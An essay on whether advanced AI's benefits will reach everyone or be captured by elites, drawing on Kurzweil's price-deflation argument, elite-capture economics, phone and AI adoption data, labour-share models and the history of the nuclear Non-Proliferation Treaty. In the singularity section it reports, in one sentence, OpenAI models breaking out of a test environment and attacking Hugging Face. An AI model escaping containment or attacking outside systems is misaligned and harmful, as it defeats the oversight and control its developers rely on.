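# Will advanced AI serve all of humanity? What public pressure and international agreements can do against elite capture

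## The question and its terms

Economists use the term "elite capture" for cases where a few people who hold wealth, office or technical control divert benefits that should reach many. The fear that this will happen with very advanced artificial intelligence is older than today's AI systems. In June 2014 Joseph Ting, an adjunct associate professor of public health in Queensland, raised this fear with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose website published their exchange, *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (2014).

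Ting was thinking of human enhancements that would give people longer lives, fitter bodies and sharper minds. He wrote that if everyone could have these, much rivalry and even war might disappear. But he thought it more likely that people who could not pay would be outdone, outlived and perhaps exploited by those who could.

Kurzweil replied that all information technology has a deflation rate of about 50%. In the late 1990s only the wealthy could afford a mobile phone, but by 2014 the world had about six billion phones that were far better and very cheap. On his account, the rich get a technology first, while it still works badly, and by the time it works well it costs almost nothing.

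He did not say how long prices take to fall by half, but his wider argument suggests a year. In Gonzalez and Kurzweil's 2011 exchange, *Will human intelligence amplication widen the divide between 'haves' and 'have nots'?*, he gave a high-school student the same 50% figure and derived it from his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technologies improve exponentially. He later told the radio programme Science Friday that cloud computing gets twice as fast every year for the same money, which means the price of computation halves every year. His reply on inequality has hardly changed. In a June 2024 newspaper interview, which Currier reposted on a copyright blog, Kurzweil again said that early mobile phones were expensive and terrible.

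Ting accepted the point about phones but said the gap remained. An average buyer in sub-Saharan Africa might own a Nokia without internet access while someone richer carried the latest iPhone, and slow, patchy networks would limit even a good handset. He expected both the best and the worst enhancements to improve, but thought prices would keep them far apart. A VentureBeat writer pressed Kurzweil on the same point and was not persuaded. The writer asked whether the poor would be able to multiply their brainpower by only five or ten if he could one day afford to multiply his by fifty and a plutocrat could multiply his by a thousand.

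Kurzweil and Ting can both be right. Suppose one person spends $1,000 a year on computing and another spends $10, at a price of $1 a unit. They get 1,000 units and 10, and when the price halves they get 2,000 and 20. Each has twice as much as before, but the ratio is still a hundred to one and the difference has grown from 990 units to 1,980. Kurzweil's reply is strong for anything with a threshold, such as a phone call or a correct diagnosis, because the ratio hardly matters once the poorer buyer reaches the threshold. It is weak where a thing's value depends on having more of it than a rival has, as in a lawsuit, a financial market or a war, and Ting was mostly worried about rivalry. Advanced AI will probably be useful for both kinds of purpose, so falling prices can resolve only part of the question.

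### Singularity and transformative AI

The singularity is a supposed period in which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast to foresee. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge expected technology to create entities more intelligent than humans, and compared the resulting change to the rise of human life on Earth. In 2005, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045.

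Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, uses the word "singularity" more loosely. His *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) describes gradual change in which each wonder becomes routine before the next arrives. By July 2026 he and Elon Musk were both saying that the singularity had begun, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). Their remarks came soon after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, saying that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

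"Transformative AI" is a more useful term for questions of distribution, because it describes AI by its effects and leaves open whether machines outthink people. It means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who encounter the definition imagine something far too small. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. However, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of the term and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous.

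Speed matters here because Kurzweil's reply assumes that latecomers lose little by waiting. People who got mobile phones ten years after the rich did lost little, because the early phones were bad. Altman's essay raises the possibility that AI will do a decade's worth of research in a year. Nobody knows whether AI will speed up research that much, but if it did, a country that received each new system one year late would be working with science ten years out of date, and whoever held the newest system could use that year to extend their lead.

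### Whose capture

Elite capture as a term of development economics owes much to Bardhan and Mookherjee (2000), in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*. Their subject was public programmes in developing countries, and whether local governments fall into the hands of the rich more easily than national ones. In their model two parties compete for the votes of the poor, the middle class and the rich. Informed voters partly judge a party by what its policy would do for them. Campaign spending sways the uninformed, and the only organised lobby, which belongs to the rich, pays for campaigns in return for policy. Each party then chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

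$$\beta_p\alpha_p U_p(\pi)+\beta_m\alpha_m U_m(\pi)+\beta_r(\alpha_r+\ell\chi G)\,U_r(\pi)$$

where, for each class, $\beta$ is its share of the population, $\alpha$ the fraction of it that is informed and $U$ its welfare. The extra term for the rich contains $\ell$, the fraction of them who pay into the lobby, $\chi$, the power of campaign money, which grows with the number of uninformed voters, and $G$, the party's chance of winning. If every voter is informed, $\chi$ is zero and everybody's welfare counts equally.

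An invented example shows the bias. Suppose half the district is poor, 40% is middle-class and 10% is rich, and that 40% of the poor, 70% of the middle class and all of the rich are informed. Then 42% of all voters are uninformed. If half of the rich fund the lobby, the party has an even chance of winning, and the voters' sensitivity to campaign money is set at 1, the party gives a rich person's welfare a weight of about 1.1 and a poor person's a weight of 0.4. Most of this gap exists because fewer of the poor are informed; lobbying adds about 0.1 to a rich person's weight. The model predicts more capture where illiteracy, poverty and inequality are greater, but it does not establish whether local or national government is more prone to capture in general. Only field studies can show how much money is diverted in practice.

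In a later working paper, Bardhan and Mookherjee define elite capture as governments giving more weight to wealthier and more powerful classes when making and carrying out policy. The term has to be broader for AI, since at least three different groups could do the capturing.

The obvious candidates for the elite are the firms that own the technology and the few states that host them, chiefly the United States and China. These states can restrict chip exports or reward obedient countries with access. Ruling groups inside the countries that receive help can also capture it, for instance when a minister's relatives get the contract to distribute donated computers. These groups are closest to the economists' model. People who depend on a foreign firm or government for AI have no election, not even a captured one, in which to remove its leaders. For example, a voter in Kenya cannot vote out OpenAI's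 board or the American president.

A remedy aimed at one of these groups can benefit another. For example, a tax on AI companies whose revenue goes directly to foreign governments takes income from the firms but may enrich a ruling family.

### Access, income and control

Benefit sharing means deliberate measures to give other countries access to a technology, the means to build it, or part of the income from it. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide the measures for AI in a similar way. A donor can share resources such as data, skilled people and compute (the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models), give access to finished systems, or transfer money. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, contrast such deliberate schemes with the passive spread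 of benefits through markets. Kurzweil's position is, in effect, that markets will spread the benefits well enough. Dennis and colleagues take that objection seriously and note that software spreads more easily than physical technology, but they argue that deliberate efforts could make the spread faster and more certain.

Three things are at stake: access (use of the technology), income (the money it earns), and control (the power to decide about it). A person can have one without the others. For example, a nurse in rural Kenya might use a free AI assistant on her phone to translate a leaflet into her patient's language. She has access, but she receives none of the company's revenue and has no say in whether the next version will handle that language, what it will cost, or whether the company will keep offering it in Kenya.

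Whole countries can be in the nurse's position. Dennis and colleagues warn that most nations may come to rely on foreign AI for growth and public services while having little influence over how it develops. On income, *What if the doomers are wrong and AI solves everything?* (2026), in the South African outlet Daily Maverick, argues that robots could relieve nearly everyone of drudgery while ownership of models, data centres and factories becomes vastly more concentrated, and that the two outcomes naturally go together. So Altman's call for cheap and widely available superintelligence is a call for access. He also says that no person, company or country should hold too much of it, which concerns control, but he leaves the rules to "society" without naming a body that would make them.

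The proposed instruments also differ in how far they shift access to AI and control over it. Companies usually sell the use of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, but keep the model itself. Anyone with enough compute can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot switch off those copies. Technology transfer, in which those who hold a technology pass know-how, equipment or production rights to those who lack it, can shift some control as well as access.

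Two further instruments come from law. A compulsory licence is a government's permission to make a patented product without the patent holder's consent, normally for a fee. The holder keeps some income but can no longer refuse permission. The common heritage of mankind is the legal principle that no state may own a resource and that all must share in its proceeds. Formally, it covers both income and control.

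### Why states find it hard to cooperate

A government can tax or regulate a firm on its own territory, but no higher authority can make states share with one another, so they have to agree to do so. Such agreements are prone to free riding, in which a state benefits from an agreement without contributing to it.

Suppose ten states consider paying for a common inspectorate for dangerous AI. Each contribution costs the payer 3 and gives each of the ten states a benefit of 1. If all pay, each gains 7. A state that stays out while the other nine pay gains 9. Whatever the others do, a state is better off by 2 if it doesn't pay. If every government reasons this way, there is no inspectorate and no state gains anything.

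Elites also have a free-rider problem. In Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, some rich people leave others to fund the lobby, and a larger, more varied group of rich people finds it harder to organise. By the same reasoning, a handful of AI firms should find it easier to act together than billions of users.

A government that is willing to pay or to hold back a risky AI project if others do the same may still refuse because it cannot tell whether they are cheating. A treaty also binds only the states that join it, and many treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice. Governments that expect a powerful member to withdraw will be slow to spend money or give up weapons just because it has signed.

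One way to overcome free riding is to offer members a benefit that outsiders cannot have. If each member of the imagined inspectorate also received AI services worth 3, a state would gain 10 by joining and 9 by staying out. Dennis and colleagues describe this kind of benefit sharing, in which states must comply with safety rules to get access. Such an offer can attract states that lack advanced AI. The United States and China already have advanced AI, so an agreement would have to offer them something else, such as markets, allies or protection from one another's mistakes.

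A treaty has to attract members and change what they do, and its members have to comply with it. These aims can conflict, because weak wording attracts signatories but requires little of them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that many AI initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. Because such texts are easy to sign, a signature is weak evidence that anyone will behave differently. Public campaigns matter partly because they can make breaking a promise more damaging at home, where voters and customers have some influence over a government or firm.

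### Four questions

Phones, reactors, medicines and satellites have little in common as technologies. Four questions make it possible to compare who gained from them:

1. Who got access, and how much later than the first users?
2. Who received the income?
3. Who decided?
4. Could the powerful withdraw?

The date a technology first arrives in a country is a poor measure of access. Daily Maverick cites the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that new technologies now reach poor countries almost as quickly as rich ones but that far fewer people there go on to use them. The quality gap that Ting described also matters for access.

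Income and price need to be considered separately, since a product can become cheap for everyone while its profits go to a few shareholders. Formal votes don't always show who decided, because a state may have a seat in an assembly but no influence over the company that owns the machines.

Everything else rests largely on goodwill, because a firm can leave a market, a donor can stop paying and a state can quit a treaty. In his reply to Ting, Kurzweil discusses access but not the possibility of its withdrawal. The nurse in Kenya may have an excellent assistant at no charge, but only for as long as a company abroad chooses to supply it.

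## Mobile phones and AI assistants: what falling prices spread

Kurzweil used the mobile phone to show that a technology soon passes from the rich to everyone else, and he was largely right about phone ownership. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, estimates that more than four in five people worldwide now own a mobile phone. Its 2025 figures appear in Creamer Media's *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains*. Ownership is above 95% in high-income economies and 66% in Africa. In low-income economies, 53% of people aged ten and over own a phone.

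The internet has spread less evenly than mobile phones. About six billion people used it in 2025 and 2.2 billion did not, according to CADE's *Global internet use reaches 6 Billion*. ITU puts use at 94% of people in high-income countries and 23% in low-income ones. These figures matter more for AI than the figures for phones, because a phone that can only call and text is of little help to someone who wants an AI assistant.

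### How phones became cheap

Better chips were only part of the reason. During the 1990s and 2000s, many governments ended the state telephone company's monopoly and licensed several mobile operators, which had to cut prices and extend coverage to win customers. Prepaid credit brought in people whom no company would have billed monthly, because they could buy a few minutes whenever they had cash, without a bank account or credit history. *Mobile Phones and Economic Development in Africa* (Aker and Mbiti, 2010) reports that mobile subscriptions in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 16 million in 2000 to 376 million in 2008.

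These customers also needed a phone they could afford. In 2005 the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, pooled orders from operators in developing countries, and Motorola agreed to supply a handset for under $40 and later one for under $30. So even the market's best success depended on regulators letting competitors in and on operators pooling their orders.

Today the handset is the main obstacle again. GSMA reports that by the end of 2025, 4.8 billion people used mobile internet on their own device, while 3.1 billion lived within reach of a mobile broadband network but did not use it. Only about 270 million people, 3% of the world's population, lived out of reach of such a network, according to Newsbeast's *Mobile internet*.

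Mobile coverage alone has not brought most Africans online. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that between 2015 and 2024 the share of Africans without coverage fell from 41% to 9%, but the share who had coverage and stayed offline rose by nearly 20 percentage points to 64%. By subtraction, mobile internet users grew from about 15% of the population to 27%, less than half the 32-point increase in coverage.

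At the end of 2025, an entry-level internet-enabled phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. A year earlier, these shares were 48% and 87%, according to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025). Data also became more affordable between 2020 and 2024, as the typical price of five gigabytes a month fell from 3.0% of average income to 1.8%.

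But the handset itself did not get cheaper. The median price of the cheapest internet-enabled model was $48 in 2020 and $54 in 2024. If it had halved every year, it would have been $3 by 2024. The later phone was probably better, as Kurzweil could reply, but a family that cannot afford $54 gains nothing from the improvement. Much of the price pays for things other than computing power, such as the battery, the screen, shipping and retail. GSMA notes that handsets tend to cost more in rural areas, where transport is expensive and middlemen take a commission.

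Price isn't the only obstacle. According to Newsbeast, 70% of all people who have coverage but stay offline have no device of their own, but among adults the figure is only about one in three. Many of the other adults lack literacy or digital skills. Women face greater barriers than men. An entry-level handset costs 23% of a woman's average monthly income in these countries and 12% of a man's. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* puts the number of men not using it at 595 million.

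AI is now making cheap phones more expensive, because AI data centres need the same kinds of memory chip as handsets. In early 2026 memory cost more than twice as much as it had two quarters before, and over the next quarter its price went up by a further 80–90%, which makes at least a 3.6-fold rise in nine months. Vivek Badrinath, the GSMA's director general, said in an interview carried by The Standard (*AI driven chip shortage slowing efforts to get world online*) that many manufacturers had cut back on low-end devices.

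The GSMA had hoped to repeat its success of 2005. Nairametrics' *GSMA warns rising smartphone costs could deepen Nigeria’s mobile internet gap* (2026) reports that a coalition led by the GSMA planned to try out a $40 smartphone in Nigeria and five other African markets. The GSMA estimates that a $30 handset could make a device affordable for almost 1.6 billion more people, but it now says memory costs have made that price unachievable. Its members earn money from every new user, so it has an interest in lower handset taxes and cheaper components. Even so, the rise in memory prices undermines the assumption that latecomers only have to wait, because demand from richer buyers for the same components can raise the price poorer people face.

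### Earlier adoption, lighter use

Other technologies have followed a similar pattern over two centuries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) distinguished two ways a country can fall behind, by starting to use a technology late or by using little of it after starting. The data behind their earlier working paper cover 25 technologies in 132 countries, according to a summary quoted by the economics blogger himaginary (2013).

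Their method compares the curves along which each technology spread in each country. Suppose one country gets its first tractors in 1920 and another in 1950. The second country's curve starts thirty years later, which is its adoption lag. Suppose also that, after adjusting for the size of the two economies, the second country has half as many tractors as the first had at the same stage. Its curve is then also lower, which reflects a difference in intensity of use that waiting does not remove.

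Comin and Mestieri added the two patterns they found, shrinking adoption lags and a growing difference in intensity of use, to a model of economic growth. In the model, late adoption explains a significant part of the growing income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the gap that opened in the twentieth. In their working paper, they attribute 80% of the income divergence since 1820 to the two patterns together.

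The 80% figure depends on the model's account of how technology raises income. Some of the causation must also run from income to technology, because poverty limits how much technology people use, as the price of a handset shows. But the measured pattern does not depend on the model, and recent mobile data fit it. Mobile networks have reached nearly everyone, yet 5G covers 4% of people in low-income countries and 84% in high-income ones, and CADE reports that mobile data use is nearly eight times higher in wealthy countries. Kurzweil's answer about lags did not address Ting's objection, which was about intensity of use.

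### How much innovators keep

Falling prices also affect income, because a firm that has to cut its price passes part of the gain to its customers. In a 2004 working paper, summarised in NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business since the Second World War had captured about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations.

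He built the estimate from two numbers. By comparing productivity with prices and profits, he estimated that an innovator initially keeps a share of about 7%. He then judged that this extra profit shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals copy the idea or improve on it, while the benefit to society continues.

A simplified example shows how 7% becomes roughly 2%. An invention saves the economy $100 a year, and its inventor keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, $4.48 in the third and so on. After sixteen years the inventor has made about $34 and the economy has saved $1,600. The inventor's share is 2.1%. (A full calculation would also discount later years.)

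Nordhaus used the same reasoning against the stock-market boom of the late 1990s. He supposed that the "new economy" was 5% of output and that its productivity growth jumped from 5% to 15% a year. If its firms could keep 90% of the resulting gains, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, which is close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. Investors were therefore pricing the shares as if firms would keep 90% of the gains, when the historical figure was nearer 2%. In a later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus made separate estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators' share of the gains was tiny.

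This is the best evidence for Kurzweil's optimism about income, but it is an average over thousands of innovations, most of which competitors could copy. An AI firm whose rivals cannot afford to train a comparable model might keep far more than 7% at the start and lose that share more slowly. The other 98% goes to those who buy the product, in proportion to how much they use it, so a farmer without a phone gets none of it.

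Nordhaus also measured only the extra profit from innovating and left out the ordinary return on buildings, machines and land. Competition could cut AI developers' profits to almost nothing while the owners of data centres, power plants and robots took most of the income in the economy.

### AI assistants so far

AI assistants reached poor countries within months, since anyone with a browser could open one, but people there use them less. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer countries it groups as the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. The gap had widened slightly in six months. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025, Singapore's share of the use of Anthropic's assistant Claude was more than four times its share of the world's working-age people,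 while Nigeria's share of use was a fifth of its share of working-age people.

Both companies measured AI use mainly through their own products, and OpenAI's figures are more encouraging. It reported in September 2025 that ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. But poor countries started from a low level, and the number of users does not measure how much each person does with the tool.

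Language affects what users get for the same price. Models learn mostly from text, and there is little digital text in most African languages. *AfroBench* (2025) tested models in 64 African languages and found that they performed much worse than in English on most tasks. The best systems have narrowed the gap in larger languages. According to OpenAI's 2025 system card, GPT-5 correctly answered about 90% of a set of translated exam questions in French, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of Nigerians speak. Its error rate in Yoruba was therefore roughly twice that in French. Yoruba is one of the better-documented African languages, so speakers of smaller ones probably fare worse.

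The price of any fixed level of ability has fallen even faster than Kurzweil's rule would suggest. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the cost of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test. It fell from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in November 2022 to $0.07 by October 2024. That is a 280-fold fall in under two years, whereas halving every year would have cut the price about fourfold.

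The best results have not become cheap in the same way. Developers spend more on training each generation, and letting a model compute for longer gives better answers to hard questions but costs more per question. In 2025 OpenAI sold a standard subscription for $20 a month and one with much heavier use of its strongest models for $200. The World Bank that year classed a country as low-income if its average annual income was $1,135 or less. For someone with an income of $1,135, a year of the standard subscription would cost more than a fifth of that income, and a year of the $200 one would cost more than twice that income.

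People can use open-weight models without a subscription. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, much less than the lag between rich and poor owners of early mobile phones. But the estimate covers only the time until someone publishes a comparable model. A clinic in Malawi that downloads a large model still needs expensive chips and steady electricity to run it, and most users would have to rent computing power from someone else.

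A few countries hold most of the computing power that others rent to run AI. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset of AI clusters and China about 15%. These shares are approximate because the dataset covered only a minority of the world's clusters. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that Oxford University researchers had found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries. Export controls on chips can keep a country from building its own data centres even when it has the money.

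Developers have also begun to withhold some capabilities from the public on safety grounds, such as advanced skill in breaking into computer systems. Early mobile phones were expensive, but manufacturers didn't consider them too dangerous to sell to the public. Until recently, people who couldn't afford the best AI model could expect an equally good one to become cheap later. That is no longer assured for capabilities that developers consider dangerous. A rival might release an open-weight equivalent, but governments might forbid that, perhaps for good reasons. Access would then depend on who counts as a trusted user, and a hospital in a poor country may find it harder to qualify than a bank in a rich one.

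### When AI replaces labour

People mostly paid for phones out of their wages, and a phone often helped them earn more. If AI does the work people are paid for, the price of an assistant can fall while its buyer's income falls faster. Someone who earns $200 a month and spends $20 of it on AI spends a tenth of her income. If the price drops to $2 and her earnings to $10, she spends a fifth.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, first published in 2017, that an innovation can enrich the innovator but also changes what everyone else's labour and property are worth. A machine that replaces workers lowers the demand for labour and raises the demand for whatever the machine needs. In principle, the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but the market does not require them to.

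The effect on wages depends on how much output grows and how far labour's share of it falls. Total wages are labour's share multiplied by output. In this invented economy, output starts at 100 and AI raises it tenfold:

| | Output | Labour's share | Total wages | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Share falls to 20% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 800 |
| Share falls to 6% | 1,000 | 6% | 60 | 940 |
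| Share falls to 3% | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 970 |

If workers receive 20% of output, they earn more than three times as much as before as a group, while owners of capital earn twenty times as much as they did. At 6% the entire gain goes to capital, and below that total wages are lower than before AI. Output is in constant prices, so the table already accounts for goods becoming cheaper. It leaves out the value of free services, which could be large but can't be used to pay rent.

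Whether labour's share falls depends partly on how easily capital can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In a standard model with capital $K$ and labour $L$,

$$\frac{\text{capital's share}}{\text{labour's share}}=\frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where $a$ is a constant. If $\sigma$ is below 1, capital and labour need each other. A clerk with one laptop gains little from a second, so as laptops multiply, each earns less for its owner and the clerk becomes the scarce part. If $\sigma$ is above 1, more capital means a larger share for capital. Start with shares of 40% and 60%, multiply capital per worker by 36 and set $\sigma$ at 2. Labour's share falls to 20%, output rises ninefold and wages triple, which is close to the table's second row.

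Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), argue that AI and robotics will move the world from the first case to the second. They think Thomas Piketty, the French economist who predicted that wealth would concentrate without limit, was wrong about the past because capital still needed workers. Once machines can do the work, owners can reinvest their income in more machines without running short of labour, and those who start with the most wealth pull further ahead. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, attracting investment with cheap labour.

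In the simple model, wages still rise because additional capital always makes workers somewhat more productive. But wages can fall if AI takes over workers' tasks. If a system can do a translator's job for a dollar an hour, employers have little reason to pay a human translator more than that. The fall in price that makes translation cheaper for customers also limits what translators can earn.

Not all economists expect wages to collapse. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better at everything, as long as compute stayed scarce. A chip used for bookkeeping cannot design drugs at the same time, so leaving the bookkeeping to people may be more profitable. In the model in Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), wages settle at the value of the compute needed to replace a worker, but labour's share of the economy tends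 towards zero. Other critics point to work that customers want a person to do, such as care or live performance. People may spend more on such work as they grow richer, which would keep $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, lower than Trammell and Patel assume.

Smith's argument gets weaker as compute gets cheaper, so it is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's. If the price of computation keeps halving, the compute that could replace a bookkeeper will soon have little value in any other use. The demand for human services is harder to dismiss, since nobody knows how much of their income people will spend on those services. But that demand would most help workers who live near rich customers.

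For most poor countries, who owns the capital may matter more than the exact labour share. In a later paper on globalisation and development, Korinek and Stiglitz warn that AI could erode the value of cheap labour, the main thing many of these countries sell to the world. A Philippine call-centre worker who loses her job to an AI system might have the same assistant on her phone as a shareholder in California. But her former wage would become income for firms abroad, where the Philippine government has little power to tax it, and she would get some of it back only if another country or company agreed to share it.

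## Nuclear technology: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, so the first countries to master nuclear technology wanted to decide who else could have it rather than leave that to the market. In 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain offered other countries a bargain, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Countries without nuclear weapons would promise not to get them, and in return the nuclear powers would share peaceful technology and work towards giving up their own weapons. The treaty now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

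### The Baruch Plan

An earlier plan went much further. On 14 June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch asked the UN Atomic Energy Commission to create an international authority over nuclear technology. Under his proposal, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and inspect and license the rest. It would also promote nuclear medicine and power, and spread its plants and stockpiles around the world.

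Baruch had adapted a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose advisers included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the two plans. Acheson and Lilienthal wanted the authority to run every uranium mine and refinery, and to place its plants so that no country would gain a decisive advantage if the scheme collapsed. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also demanded swift punishment for violators, which no great power should be able to veto in the UN Security Council.

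The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should make the first concession. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls worked. A survey of uranium deposits would come early, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources while the Americans still had their bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining power lay in the secrecy of its research and uranium supplies, and that Washington wanted both revealed before deciding whether to continue with the deal.

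Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the great powers would keep their veto. The United States, which was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces, refused. According to OSTI's *international control*, an official American history, it would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls while it saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe.

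The commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. He had a point, but a fairer timetable would probably not have won Stalin over. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that in August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

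Many American officials were just as reluctant. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed the Soviets would need another ten or twenty years to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). They tested one in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that any inspection system could have satisfied both sides. Inspectors free to search the Soviet Union for a hidden bomb factory would have seen much else that Stalin wanted to keep secret.

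### Atoms for Peace

By the end of 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up. On 8 December, President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal to the UN General Assembly in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The nuclear powers would keep their weapons but hand some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity.

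The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it did not become the fuel bank Eisenhower had described. Supplier countries preferred to sell reactors and fuel directly to customers they chose. The agency's reserve in Kazakhstan, which holds reactor fuel for members whose normal supplies fail, dates only from 2019, according to The Astana Times' *Third Time is the Charm* (2026). For most of the nuclear age, a country that depended on imported fuel had no international reserve to turn to if its supplier cut it off.

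Control of the agency is uneven too. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* that 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, while the general conference of members elects the other 22, taking regional balance into account. The agency can inspect nuclear sites and report violations, but it cannot punish anyone. The Security Council decides on sanctions, and the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain still have the veto there that Baruch wanted to remove.

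### Who gave up what

The NPT took effect in 1970. It counts as a nuclear-weapon state any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which means the same five that hold the vetoes. Its main articles divide the duties as follows:

| Article | Who it binds | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | They may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them. |
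| II | All other members | They may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. |
| III | All other members | They must let the IAEA check all their peaceful nuclear material. |
| IV | Everyone | Members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and those able to help others should do so. |
| VI | Everyone | Members must negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament. |
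| X | Everyone | A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. |

As soon as they joined the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them, and inspectors could check that they complied. The five recognized nuclear powers gave up little by promising not to transfer their weapons, since few governments want to do that. They also promised to negotiate disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline and provided no inspectors to check their progress.

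The other members did gain some assurance about one another. Suppose two neighbouring countries would each prefer that neither had the bomb, but each would build one if it thought the other was doing so. Both gain from a treaty that lets each check on the other, even if the five nuclear powers never disarm. For many governments, this was probably a better reason to join than anything the five had promised.

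The checks work mainly like bookkeeping. A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 50 kg should have 70 kg left. If inspectors find only 62 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Bookkeeping cannot reveal undeclared sites. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

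The treaty was originally set to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the countries without nuclear weapons lost their best means of pressure, the threat to let it lapse. In return they received further promises, including support for a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) notes that in 2015 the United States blocked agreement because of a proposal for a conference on this zone.

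### Has the treaty limited the spread of weapons?

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists them as the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

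Kennedy was giving a warning, not a careful forecast, and the fact that nine countries have nuclear weapons does not prove that the treaty worked. Countries that don't want the bomb have little to lose by joining. If only these countries joined, members would have fewer weapons programmes than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used countries' wider record of joining treaties to estimate how likely each was to join the NPT, then compared members with non-members that had been similarly likely to join. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of members and non-members, but few countries have ever pursued nuclear weapons, and a government's attitude to other treaties may reveal little about its secret military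 plans.

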